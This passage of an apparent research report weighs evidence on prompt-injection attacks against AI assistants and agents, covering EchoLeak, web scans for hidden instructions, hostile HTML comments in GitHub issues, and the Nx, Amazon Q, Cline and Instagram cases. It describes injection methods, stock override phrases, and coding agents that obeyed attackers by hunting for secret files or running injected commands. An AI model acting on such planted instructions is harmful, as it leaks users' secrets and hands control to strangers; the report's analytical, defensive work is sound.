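Privacy rules also limit what a vendor can search. The most useful records are the texts of emails, questions and answers, which are also the customer's most confidential data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, and a business customer's contract may forbid the vendor's staff to read its content. A vendor following such rules might know when the assistant answered a question but no longer have the question, the answer or the documents the assistant used.

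Even complete records are hard to search for hostile instructions, because attackers can phrase them in many ways. A search for the sentences in Aim Labs' email would find only emails that copied them. Searching for the attack's technical steps, such as the unusual link format or the call to the Teams service, would work better, but it would miss an attacker who got the data out another way.

A vendor can test its search for attacks by checking whether it finds the researchers' trials, which should have left traces on its servers. A search for EchoLeak that misses Aim Labs' tests would probably miss a criminal's attack too. If Microsoft announced that it had searched certain months of records and found only the researchers' traffic, customers could take the result seriously. Microsoft has said nothing like this in its public statements on the three flaws.

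### Incentives to look and to tell

Reassuring customers helps Microsoft sell Copilot. Finding a victim would bring awkward conversations with customers, legal duties and possibly lawsuits. Under the EU's data protection regulation, for instance, a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf must notify that customer of a breach without undue delay after becoming aware of it. Because the duty begins with awareness, a vendor that doesn't look for breaches has fewer to report.

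A false denial would be risky for a vendor, however, because a victim could later produce evidence or an attacker could publish the stolen data. A vendor would more plausibly make a true but narrow statement, or avoid the subject, as Microsoft did with Reprompt.

The companies that find these flaws have the opposite incentive, because most of them sell protection. When Aim published EchoLeak, it was already offering clients interim defences for other AI applications that might have the same weakness. Gruss told Goldman that he would be "terrified" if he were leading a company introducing agents. A confirmed victim would have been good publicity for Aim or Varonis, yet neither claimed to have found one. This suggests that they knew of none, although they would have had difficulty detecting one.

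### CVE entries for software that nobody installs

The CVE register is most useful for software that customers install themselves, because an entry lists which versions to replace. Customers had nothing to replace for EchoLeak, and Microsoft said in its advisory that it issued the CVE "to provide further transparency". The official record, as republished in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" and has a dash in place of a version number. CVEFeed still advises readers in its *CVE-2025-32711* to update Copilot to the latest version.

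Vendors can also fix a flaw in a hosted service without registering a CVE number for it. Varonis' account of Reprompt describes the attack in detail and reports Microsoft's fix, but gives no CVE number. Without a number, a flaw has no public record where anyone could add evidence of exploitation, and it cannot enter CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws even if many attackers have used it.

CISA adds its own assessment to the records of many registered flaws. It uses a decision scheme called SSVC, whose exploitation field can be set to none, public proof of concept, or active. CISA gave EchoLeak the value "none" on 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public. GCVE's copy from November 2026 shows that CISA saved its part of the record again on 3 November 2026 without changing the decision or its timestamp. Somebody may have reviewed the case and reached the same answer, but the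 old timestamp makes a routine technical update more likely.

The value "none" was questionable from the start because Aim Labs had published its attack chain on 11 June. CVEFeed now lists six public exploits or proofs of concept on GitHub. Such material would ordinarily justify the value "public proof of concept" under CISA's scheme. The field therefore seems to reflect a quick judgement from June 2025 rather than a continuing investigation.

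Microsoft's severity score for EchoLeak contains the code "E:U". STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), an entry on another Copilot flaw, explains that "E:U" means the maturity of the exploit code is "unproven". "E:U" was still in the EchoLeak record after Microsoft updated its part in February 2026, eight months after Aim Labs had described a working attack. Neither "E:U" nor CISA's "none" shows that anyone searched Copilot's logs.

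The record also comes with an EPSS score, a statistical estimate of the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, eighteen months after Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak for every customer, the flaw's score was about 7 percent, higher than that of roughly 94 percent of scored flaws.

### The catalogue of known exploited flaws

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue has stricter criteria than the exploitation field, because a flaw must also have a clear remedy to be listed. The security company AppSecure notes that EchoLeak is not in the catalogue, and GCVE's November 2026 copy of the record shows no sign of an entry.

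CISA's catalogue includes a flaw in Langflow, an open-source platform for building agents, but that listing is weak evidence about enterprise assistants. Companies install Langflow on their own servers, where attackers can scan for it and incident responders can examine what the attackers did. These companies must also apply the update themselves, so a warning from CISA is useful to them. With Copilot, the evidence would be on Microsoft's servers, and by the time CISA heard of an attack, Microsoft might already have fixed the flaw for everyone. EchoLeak's absence from the catalogue would therefore be unsurprising even if someone had used it.

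### How a demonstration turns into a reported attack

Aviatrix, a company that sells network security for cloud systems, has published two accounts of Reprompt on its website, and they contradict each other.

| | Aviatrix, first account | Aviatrix, second account |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | "Exploited in the wild" | No evidence of exploitation in the wild |
| Product | Microsoft Copilot and similar enterprise chatbots | Copilot Personal, with enterprise versions unaffected |
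| CVE | CVE-2026-XXXXX, a placeholder | CVE-2025-64671, described as letting an attacker run code locally |
| Estimated downtime | 2 days | 3 days |
| Estimated loss | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The account that reports exploitation lists four articles as sources and marks each one "Verified", but at least three of them don't support that label. The Malwarebytes article reports no evidence of exploitation. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot vulnerability allowed attackers to quietly steal your personal data* (2026) has an alarming headline but describes only what Varonis showed to be possible. The Ars Technica article is about the researchers' own tests. The placeholder number suggests that someone, or some program, filled in a template without checking every field. Both accounts also estimate the financial damage, though one reports no evidence that any damage occurred.

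Aviatrix's mistaken account does not confirm an attack, because Aviatrix had no first-hand knowledge of one and names nobody who did. A reader looking for confirmed attacks could easily accept it anyway, because it gives a date, a product, a status label and a sum of money.

Loose wording can cause the same confusion on a smaller scale. Security writers often say a flaw "allowed attackers" to steal data when they mean it would have allowed them to. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) uses this phrase, so someone collecting incidents from such summaries could count SearchLeak as a theft. AppSecure writes that EchoLeak has "known exploitability", which is true in that researchers exploited it, but a hurried reader will think attackers did too.

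Reassuring claims also become stronger when they are repeated. Microsoft's sentence about EchoLeak became "no data breach" in Windows Central's headline. A post on a forum run by the antivirus brand Norton, *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, added "never used in the wild" to its title and said the flaw "was patched before it could be used in the wild", although an attacker could have used it at any time before the fix.

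## What hostile instructions have been found in circulation?

Anyone with enough computing power can search public web pages for text that tries to instruct AI systems, unlike Microsoft's logs, which outsiders cannot search. Such text could reach an enterprise assistant when, for example, an employee asks it to research a supplier online. Several teams published such searches in 2026, and their findings merit at most the grade of observed attempts.

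### Searches of the open web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a free archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. The researchers first searched for pages containing well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of these matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, so Google's Gemini model then judged whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page's subject or looked out of place, and people reviewed the results.

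Many of the genuine instructions were harmless or self-serving. Some asked visiting AI systems to change their tone of voice, add context to a summary, or recommend the site's owner over competitors. Others told AI systems to stay away, and one was meant to lure them to a page that streams endless text. A small number were meant to steal data, and some to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google considered both kinds crude and thought most of the destructive ones came from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. It saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025. The post doesn't identify an enterprise assistant as a target or report that any system obeyed.

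Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found a relative increase of 32 percent in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. The post contains no count for either month, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Detections can also rise without more people attacking, because Common Crawl does not copy exactly the same pages each month, and a single site owner who adds a hidden line to a page template can produce hundreds of new detections.

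Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the same archive's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. They grouped similar matches, reviewed all 27,860, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts, roughly equivalent to websites. They found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines.

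Only 13 of these 15,387 injections were attempts to extract data, nine targeting the AI system's standing instructions and four targeting other secrets. Another 157 contained commands, including some to delete files or a database. If Google's malicious category was about as large as these two groups combined, a 32 percent rise would mean around 54 more injections, perhaps on a handful of sites. This is a rough estimate because the two teams used different phrases and categories.

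Site owners wrote about four fifths of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. Khodayari and colleagues concluded that most of the text was meant for crawlers and scrapers, the programs that collect web content in bulk. The most common template was text directing an AI system to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, which would spoil a scraper's data but do little harm to a company. The researchers inferred the intended targets from the wording and thought customer-support agents were the main targets of the commands and the attempted data theft. They also found 48 injections that praised a job candidate to AI screening systems. These two findings are the most relevant to business agents, but the wording doesn't show that such an agent ever visited the pages.

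The team also tested how often 13 models followed such text when summarising web pages, across 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the injected text most often, in up to 8 percent of trials. The rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the input included the page's structure. The trials measured whether the summary followed the injected text, so they don't show how an agent with access to mail or payments would behave.

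### Individual pages from security companies

Unit 42 used its own telemetry instead of a public archive for its March 2026 report on the fake "military glasses" page. The report listed 22 techniques for hiding or wording an instruction. The glasses page contained 24 attempts, some of which the page's author had labelled by number and method in the code. They included zero-size text, white text on white, commands in several languages, and instructions that the page assembled only after it had loaded. The page targeted an ad checker, which is a business's own AI but not an enterprise assistant.

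Unit 42 reported its wider results as percentages without giving a total. "Irrelevant output" made up 28.6 percent of the attackers' aims, data destruction 14.2 percent and evading content moderation 9.5 percent. These shares are very close to 6, 3 and 2 out of 21, so the sample may have been small. The examples vary widely in seriousness. One page contained an instruction for AI readers to print the word "cabbage" five million times, while a line in the footer of a personal website was meant to extract a company's contact data.

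Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published the same week as Google's post, describes ten pages that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for four phrases, including "ignore previous instructions". One page contained step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 had already listed the same website in March, so adding the two companies' findings would count it twice.

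Sewani generally took the most threatening reading of each page, but some pages also have a more innocent explanation. One page contained a request for a secret API key (a password that one program uses to access another) and an instruction not to reveal "the flag". That is the usual name for the hidden prize in hacking puzzles, so the page may have belonged to a game. Another injection was labelled "AI funnies". Sewani took the label for an attempt to look harmless, but the author could equally have been joking.

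Sewani also listed hidden text that redirects visitors to another site among the most widely deployed patterns. His example told the AI to send users to kassoon.com and ended with "Stop here". Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 injections of the same form with the same ending, all on a single host. A pattern can therefore appear on hundreds of pages even if only one site owner uses it. Sewani thought shared wording across different sites pointed to organised tooling, but people can also simply copy a well-known phrase.

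### How the press reported Google's study

On 27 April 2026, AI News (2026) reported that public web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed the warning to Google's researchers. Google had reported text it found on web pages but had not described a hijacked agent at any company. The only attack on a company in the AI News article is a hypothetical one in which a recruiter's agent visits a candidate's website, finds hidden text there and emails out the staff directory. The article omits the pranks and Google's remarks about low sophistication.

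A week later, Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, wrote that Google and Forcepoint had reported attacks "executed against production AI systems in the wild". Google did not say this in its post. Sewani came closer in Forcepoint's post, concluding that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes". But his evidence is only the pages themselves, and he names no agent that read one and no payment or deletion that followed. So the exaggeration began partly with the security companies. Unit 42 also wrote that attackers were actively weaponising the technique, although it said in the same report that it knew of no confirmed success against ad checkers.

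Other outlets stayed much closer to the evidence. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* gave Google's main reservation in its headline, but described the 32 percent increase as a rise in malicious "attempts", which suggests more activity by attackers than a count of detections can show. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

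### "Summarise" links that write to an assistant's memory

In February 2026, Microsoft's researchers described companies that were planting instructions in AI assistants' memory through "summarise" links. Like the links used in Reprompt and RovoBlast, these open an assistant with text already in the chat box. A visitor who clicks one expects a summary of the page, but the text also contains an instruction for the assistant to store and apply in later conversations.

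This kind of injection is more likely to reach a working assistant than hidden text on a web page is, because the visitor's own click delivers it to a logged-in session. If the visitor is an employee and the link opens the company's assistant, the planted text could affect later advice, such as which supplier to choose. The senders were businesses, and biased advice is a more likely harm than stolen data. The links are evidence of attempts, but to confirm that one worked, somebody would have to find the instruction in an assistant's stored memory and show that it changed a later answer.

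### Hidden text on GitHub

The clearest attempts to attack companies' own agents appear on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Anyone with an account can file an "issue", such as a bug report, or a "pull request", which proposes a change to the code. Many projects now use agents to sort issues and review changes, and some of these agents can run commands or use secret access tokens. So strangers can write directly to a company's agent, as they can through the enquiry forms in the Salesforce demonstrations.

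*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, November 2026) examined 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments. The researchers looked for HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code that GitHub doesn't display to people but that an agent usually receives. After two AI models screened this hidden text, the researchers removed passages from the projects' own templates and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand. They confirmed 2,281 pieces of hidden text meant for AI systems. Only 43 of these were attacks, about one for every 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments examined.

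Most of the other findings were routine. Two thirds of the total were notes that projects used to coordinate their own agents, for instance to stop two agents from taking the same task. The rest either restricted agents or influenced what they wrote, for example by asking an AI reviewer to comment in Japanese.

Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a specific agent that the targeted project ran, and 19 appeared in projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In July 2026, for example, somebody filed what looked like a routine bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. Hidden text in the report addressed the agent that looks for duplicate reports and claimed that it was in maintenance mode. The text then told the agent to use its real command tool to put an encoded copy of the project's access token where a later step might make it public. The encoding would have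 defeated GitHub's automatic masking of secrets. Nine of the attacks named an agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers had studied how the project worked.

In another issue, filed with a Microsoft project, the hidden text said the report had already passed review and instructed the sorting agent to let it through. The glasses advertisement used the same trick. In total, 19 attacks sought secrets, 16 tried to make the agent do another job for the attacker, and eight tried to forge its verdict. One account was responsible for 11 of those 16. It filed the same issue text in its own projects, telling any agent that worked on the issue to follow the account and star its projects, GitHub's equivalent of "liking" them.

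A few of the 43 attacks may have been researchers' tests rather than real attempts. Six sent data to services that security testers often use to prove that their instructions worked, and several attacks targeted projects that pay rewards for reported flaws. The typical account was almost three years old. Nakibly and Babo excluded tests that were clearly labelled and harmless, but they counted these six because the services can receive real secrets.

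The study does not establish whether any of the targeted agents obeyed. The researchers replayed the attacks offline against five models set up to act as those agents, and one small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them. None worked after the researchers removed the HTML comments. Thirty-four of the attacks were still in place, unedited, on 10 November 2026. In a separate, harmless case, a project used hidden text to ask any agent filling in its template to identify itself, and one did.

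The GitHub figures show no growth in attacks. The researchers had complete coverage of new issues and pull requests from June to September 2026, and they found 15, 5, 8 and 4 attacks in those months. Without the 11 bait issues, the June figure is 4. Over the same period, the overall rate of hidden text for AI systems more than doubled, mainly because more projects were instructing their own agents. Counting every hidden instruction as an attack would therefore have produced a steep but misleading rise.

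The study also shows that unreviewed totals from automatic scanners deserve little trust. The stronger of the two screening models labelled 1,019 of the hand-reviewed items as attacks, and reviewers confirmed 32 of them. They found the other 11 attacks among items the model had labelled as only steering. When the researchers tried a keyword search on one month of GitHub data, 116 of the 123 remaining candidates were false alarms, mostly ordinary English phrases and people discussing prompt injection.

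The search left out attacks written in visible text, although researchers had already shown that a pull request's title alone can make an agent leak credentials. It also covered only public projects and included limited coverage of comments.

| Search | Where the researchers looked | What they counted | Were enterprise assistants or business agents the target? | Did any system in use obey an attacker? |
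|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Common Crawl snapshots | No totals, a 32 percent rise in the malicious category | None identified | None reported |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl snapshot, plus Censys and Shodan | 15,387 injections, 13 of them for data theft | A few, judging by the wording | Laboratory trials only |
| Unit 42 | Its own telemetry | 22 techniques, no total of pages | An ad checker and recruitment tools | None confirmed for ad checkers |
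| Sewani | Forcepoint's telemetry | 10 pages | None identified | None shown |
| Nakibly and Babo | GitHub | 43 attacks in issues and pull requests | Yes, 24 aimed at a project's own agent | Offline replays only |

### Email, documents and support tickets

The demonstrations against Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce used email, shared documents and web forms, none of which the web searches cover. Emails exist only in the mailboxes and servers they pass through, shared documents usually require a login, and support tickets and sales enquiries go straight into the company's own database. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login, so it could not have copied any of this material. It also lacks most social media, which Google said it would cover in a separate study.

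A public page is also a poor way to attack a specific company, because the attacker must wait for that company's assistant to visit. Someone who wants one firm's quotations would do better to email the firm. Searches of the web for hostile instructions therefore mostly find ones written to influence any AI system that visits, often by site owners who are annoyed by scrapers or want free advertising. Few of these instructions try to steal data, but that is weak evidence about what arrives in company inboxes.

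The security company CrowdStrike describes one observed attempt by email, a phishing message with hidden text aimed at AI mail triage tools, which sort incoming messages and help decide which are dangerous. This is closer to EchoLeak than anything on the open web, since the text was addressed to an AI system that handles a company's mail. Its purpose was probably different, however. A triage tool that obeyed the text would let the message through, and the criminal would still have to deceive the employee who read it.

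*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney, Forcepoint) describes a laboratory demonstration, although its title sounds like news of an attack. Forcepoint's researcher built an email summariser without safeguards and sent it both ordinary and hostile messages, so the report does not provide a second case of hostile instructions in circulation.

One email cannot show how common such messages are, and a large study of phishing emails does not show it either. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, analysed 2.9 million distinct phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026, collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition. They wanted to study what victims see, so they first deleted any text that an email's code marked as hidden. They also sorted the emails by what each asked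 its recipient to do, such as open a link or make a phone call, and had no category for instructions to an AI system. Instructions in white text on a white background might have survived the deletion, but the results would not have revealed them.

Park and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to classify the emails and, as a precaution, told it to ignore any instructions in them. Their study also shows why counting emails with hidden text would not reveal how many contain instructions meant for AI. Criminals have long put invisible characters into phishing emails to confuse ordinary spam filters. In one example, a button read "Download SSA Document", but its code had the digits 33191 scattered between the visible letters. A researcher would have to read the hidden text and decide whom it was meant for, as the GitHub team did.

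A collection of reported phishing emails may also miss the messages that matter most here, because people only report emails they have noticed and found suspicious. EchoLeak worked without the employee opening the email. That email never mentioned AI, so a mail provider searching every inbox for "ignore previous instructions" would probably not have found it.

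## When has an AI agent acted on an attacker's instructions?

Four well-documented cases from July 2025 to May 2026 bear on this question. Three involve coding agents, which read and change software and can usually run commands on the computer where they work. The fourth involves a support assistant for Instagram users. First-hand evidence shows that agents did what attackers asked in the Nx attack of August 2025 and in the Instagram case, but neither is a clear example of prompt injection. An attack on the coding tool Cline looks most like prompt injection, but one piece of proof is missing.

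### The Nx packages

Nx is a tool for building and testing large software projects. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download shared code. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* gives the Nx team's own account. The project had an automatic check on GitHub that passed the title of each proposed change to the command line. The attackers put commands in a title, and the server ran them. Through this break-in, which did not involve a language model, the attackers eventually obtained the token that Nx used to publish its packages.

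The malicious packages stayed on npm for about four hours. Installing one started a script that collected access tokens and other credentials from the developer's computer and uploaded them to a new public page on the developer's GitHub account. The script also looked for three AI assistants that developers run from the command line: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. If the script found one, it started the assistant with the usual permission prompts switched off and gave it a written task.

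*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by Wiz, a cloud security company that helped victims respond, reproduces three versions of this task. The first asked the assistant to search the disk for files whose names suggested cryptocurrency wallets or secret keys, and to write a list of their locations. The script then uploaded the files, so the assistant only had to find them. A later version told the assistant that it was an authorised penetration tester, someone a company hires to attack its own systems. The GTG-1002 espionage group had used a similar pretext successfully on Claude, but Wiz found that it led to refusals in the Nx attack.

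Many of the attempts failed. Wiz found at least one of the assistants on about half of the victims' computers, but some of the assistants had no credit left or no valid login. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because Gemini could by default read only the folder it was working in. That restriction is what Zenity calls a hard boundary, while Claude's refusals depended on its training. In many other runs, the assistant searched only Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless files.

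Some assistants carried out the task. GitGuardian (2025), which searches code for leaked credentials, analysed the data on the public pages and found that the script had targeted AI tools on 366 computers. On 95 of them (26 percent), the assistant had written the requested list. Wiz reports that theft with AI help succeeded in under a quarter of cases, but it seems to have included victims who had no assistant. Its 250 cases with uploaded files came from a sample of more than a thousand.

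The assistants added little to what the attackers stole. Wiz counted fewer than 100 valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files the assistants helped find, compared with more than 2,000 secrets from the whole first phase of the attack, so the AI step contributed less than about 5 percent. Wiz saw no sign that the AI step led to any theft of cryptocurrency, which the first version of the task was meant to find. *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, by the security company Safety, similarly calls the prompts "not very effective" and notes that the results depended on which assistant the victim had installed.

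Most of the damage came from GitHub tokens that the script had collected without AI. On 28 August the attackers used them to make victims' private code public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 exposed repositories (project folders on GitHub), and GitGuardian counted 10,767.

Strumpflohner writes only that the packages "attempted to use" AI tools. Wiz and GitGuardian proved that some assistants obeyed by examining the results, which the script had published. Wiz also contacted more than 50 major organisations among the victims, and most said they had not heard about it before. The case is therefore confirmed exploitation of coding agents in real use. The evidence that the agents obeyed is good, though there is much weaker evidence that their obedience made a difference to the attack.

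The Nx attack is also an unusual case of attack through instructions, because the attackers' program was already running on the developer's computer with the developer's rights. It gave the assistant its task as if the developer had typed it, so the assistant could only judge the request by its content. An attacker in that position can also search the disk with ordinary code. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a stranger's email could steer an assistant that reads a company's mail.

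### The Amazon Q extension

Six weeks before the Nx attack, somebody tried to make Amazon's coding assistant destroy its users' data. On 13 July 2025, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*, a GitHub user added malicious code to the Amazon Q extension for VS Code, a popular code editor. Amazon unknowingly released the altered extension to customers four days later as version 1.84.0. The code contained an instruction for Amazon Q to return the computer to a nearly factory-new state and delete files and cloud resources. Tom's Hardware reports that the instruction included commands for shutting down cloud servers, emptying storage and removing user accounts.

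AWS, Amazon's cloud division, explains in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that the attacker got in through a GitHub token in its build system that had mistakenly been given overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to change the extension's public code, and the next release automatically included the change. AWS revoked the token and replaced the extension with version 1.85.0.

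AWS states that the malicious code reached customers but "was unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error", and so changed nothing in their systems. *CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that the code did run when the user opened the extension, but that the error prevented it from calling Amazon Q. TechRadar reports that some researchers disputed Amazon's claim that the code would not execute, and the database entry partly supports them. In both official accounts, Amazon Q never received the instruction.

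A spokesperson also told Tom's Hardware that Amazon had "confirmed that no customer resources were impacted". That statement alone would be open to the same doubts as Microsoft's about EchoLeak, because Amazon couldn't necessarily see files being deleted from a customer's own laptop. But outsiders can test the reason Amazon gave, because the extension's code is public and AWS published a digital fingerprint of version 1.84.0. Anyone who still has a copy can check that it is genuine and look for the error.

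The break-in at Amazon's repository succeeded and counts as an attack on surrounding software. The case is only an observed attempt at an attack through instructions. It doesn't show whether Amazon Q would have refused to delete a user's files, because the attacker's instructions never reached it.

### Cline's bug-report agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers set up another agent, based on Claude, to sort and answer new bug reports on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands on the server that processed it. The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) how a stranger could have used this setup to take over Cline's releases.

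The attack starts with the title of a bug report, which the system copied straight into Claude's input. Khan's test title mentioned a tool error and included an instruction to install a helper program before continuing. Installing the program would run a script chosen by the attacker before Claude could read it. The title only had to be a plausible English sentence, whereas the Nx attackers had needed one containing working commands.

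After that step, the attack no longer needed the model. GitHub keeps a cache of files for each project to speed up later jobs, and at the time it deleted older files as soon as the cache exceeded 10 gigabytes. The attacker's script could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. Cline's nightly release job would load the altered files and run the attacker's code, which would have access to the tokens for publishing Cline.

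Khan tried the first step on his own copy of the project, and Claude ran the command in every attempt. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and, after several unanswered messages, published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. In *Post-mortem*, the company's own account, Rizwan (2026) admits that staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

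On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent, on the user's computer. The version remained available for about eight hours. Rizwan reports that everything else in the package matched the previous release and that nobody had taken user data. A security company quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the tool has around 90,000 downloads a week. At that average rate, there would be an estimated 4,000 downloads in eight hours, some of them by automated systems.

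Cline has confirmed the misuse of its token and the unauthorised release, but not that the attacker obtained the token through the bug-report agent. Rizwan explains what an attacker "could" do with the flaw and writes that a third party used the token, but doesn't say how that party got it.

The best evidence on this point comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), by the researcher who demonstrated the attack on Salesforce Einstein. Bargury found that on 28 January an account named "glthub-actions", spelled with an L to resemble GitHub's name, had filed a bug report with the real Cline project. The report's title contained an instruction for Claude to install a helper program from a copy of Cline that the account controlled. The account's owner had since deleted the report or lost it with the account, but Bargury recovered the text from GH Archive, a public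 record of GitHub activity. The wording closely resembled Khan's tests, which had been publicly visible since early January.

This makes it very likely that the hostile text reached Claude, because Cline's system ran the agent automatically on new reports. Other traces suggest that an attack then succeeded. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly releases failed in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of Cacheract, a tool he had published for tampering with GitHub caches. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone claiming to hold Cline tokens that still worked. He passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all the tokens. The unauthorised release a week later showed that the npm token still worked.

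Nobody has shown that the bug report led to the damaged cache. None of Khan, Bargury and Cline presents a log in which Claude runs the command from the report of 28 January. The account that opened the report closed it about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error", then opened and closed several more test reports over the following days. An attacker might do this to hide a success, or because the first attempts had failed. Bargury's evidence about the script is also inconsistent. He writes that he could not recover the file that the helper program would have fetched, but his list of evidence marks the same file as recovered.

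Khan was more cautious about the route than Bargury. When he described the damaged caches, he wrote that it was "unclear" whether the bug-report agent had been the way in, though it was the most obvious path. He is probably right about the path, because tampering with the cache required running code in one of the project's own jobs, and anyone who could write a convincing title could get the agent to do that. But more than one person may have found the flaw in the seven weeks it was open, so different people may have filed the January report and published the February release.

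Later accounts differ in how much of this uncertainty they report. In the AI Incident Database, an unknown actor "reportedly exploited" the agent. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) presents the route as fact and says the actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. Cline had already removed the agent by then, so the actor can only have used a token stolen earlier.

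Bargury thinks the January attacker was hunting for bug bounties, which some companies pay for reported flaws. A day earlier, the same account had attacked a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bounty hunters. The harmless payload in the Cline release fits this explanation. But Cline had not given permission, so a successful attack would still count as exploitation rather than a demonstration.

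The agent probably followed the attacker's instructions, but the published evidence does not prove it. A log from the server that ran Claude on 28 January would probably show whether it did.

### Instagram accounts and Meta's support assistant

In the largest confirmed case, the attackers spoke to the agent directly, so they didn't need to plant text for it to read. Meta launched an AI support assistant in March 2026 whose tasks included helping people locked out of their Instagram accounts. On 5 June Meta wrote to the attorneys general of several US states, and its letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), confirms that unauthorised third parties had exploited a vulnerability in an "AI-assisted account recovery system".

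Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) describes a method that attackers shared in videos on the messaging service Telegram. They first used a VPN, which hides a user's location, to appear to be in the same area as the account's owner. They then asked Meta's AI support assistant to link the account to their own email address. The system sent a password reset link to that address, which let them choose a new password and log in. This failed only if the owner had switched on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

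Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the stolen Instagram accounts included those of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, which briefly displayed pro-Iranian images and messages. Attackers also targeted short usernames, which they could resell. Meta says it has no evidence of what personal information the intruders viewed, though they could have opened private messages, contact details and photos.

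The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* put the total number of people affected at 20,225. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, treats this as a minimum, but the real figure may be lower. SecurityWeek explains that Meta counted people without two-factor authentication whose passwords had been reset through the tool and whose accounts hackers had probably entered. Meta's lawyer said some of them may have reset their own passwords.

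The starting date is also uncertain. Meta's filing in Maine lists 17 April as the date of the incident, but Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May, the day the method began to spread on Telegram. If 17 April is just the date of the first suspicious reset, the account's rightful owner may have made that reset. Otherwise, attackers used the assistant for six weeks before Meta noticed.

Meta disputes that the AI was at fault. Amber Hannah, the company's associate general counsel, wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". She blamed a bug "in a separate code path", which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. In Meta's version, the assistant passed on a request that any customer might make, and ordinary software then failed to reject it. But Whittaker writes that hackers "repeatedly tricked" the chatbot.

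Meta has an interest in blaming a bug rather than a product it is promoting, and outsiders cannot inspect the code, but its planned repair fits its explanation. Meta said that before relaunching the tool, it would make the recovery system check the email address against the account's records before any reset. A web form with the same missing check would have been just as easy to abuse. If Meta had left the model to decide who owned an account, the attack would have depended on persuading the model, and a better-trained one might have stopped it.

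The case is confirmed exploitation of a business agent, since Meta itself reports that outsiders got the system to carry out their requests. It isn't established as prompt injection, because the case doesn't show that anyone deceived the model or displaced another person's instructions. The test of whether the attack would work if the model ignored the attacker's text doesn't help here. The attack would have failed, but an assistant that ignored such requests couldn't have helped the real owners either.

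### Office assistants

The best-documented attacks on office assistants, such as EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, remain demonstrations. That does not rule out a theft through another weakness in Copilot, Gemini, Agentforce or ServiceNow's Now Assist, or a theft that a company discovered but did not disclose.

The victim of an attack through an office assistant would also find it harder to count the losses than Meta did. Every Instagram account theft began with a password reset, which Meta's systems recorded and could match with other account data. When an assistant leaks an email while answering a question, the record may show only an employee using the product normally.

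### Do coding agents dominate?

| Kind of system | Case | Grade of evidence | Who confirmed what | Weakest link in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Nx, August 2025 | Confirmed exploitation | Wiz and GitGuardian found the results of the assistants' searches | The assistants' share of the harm was small |
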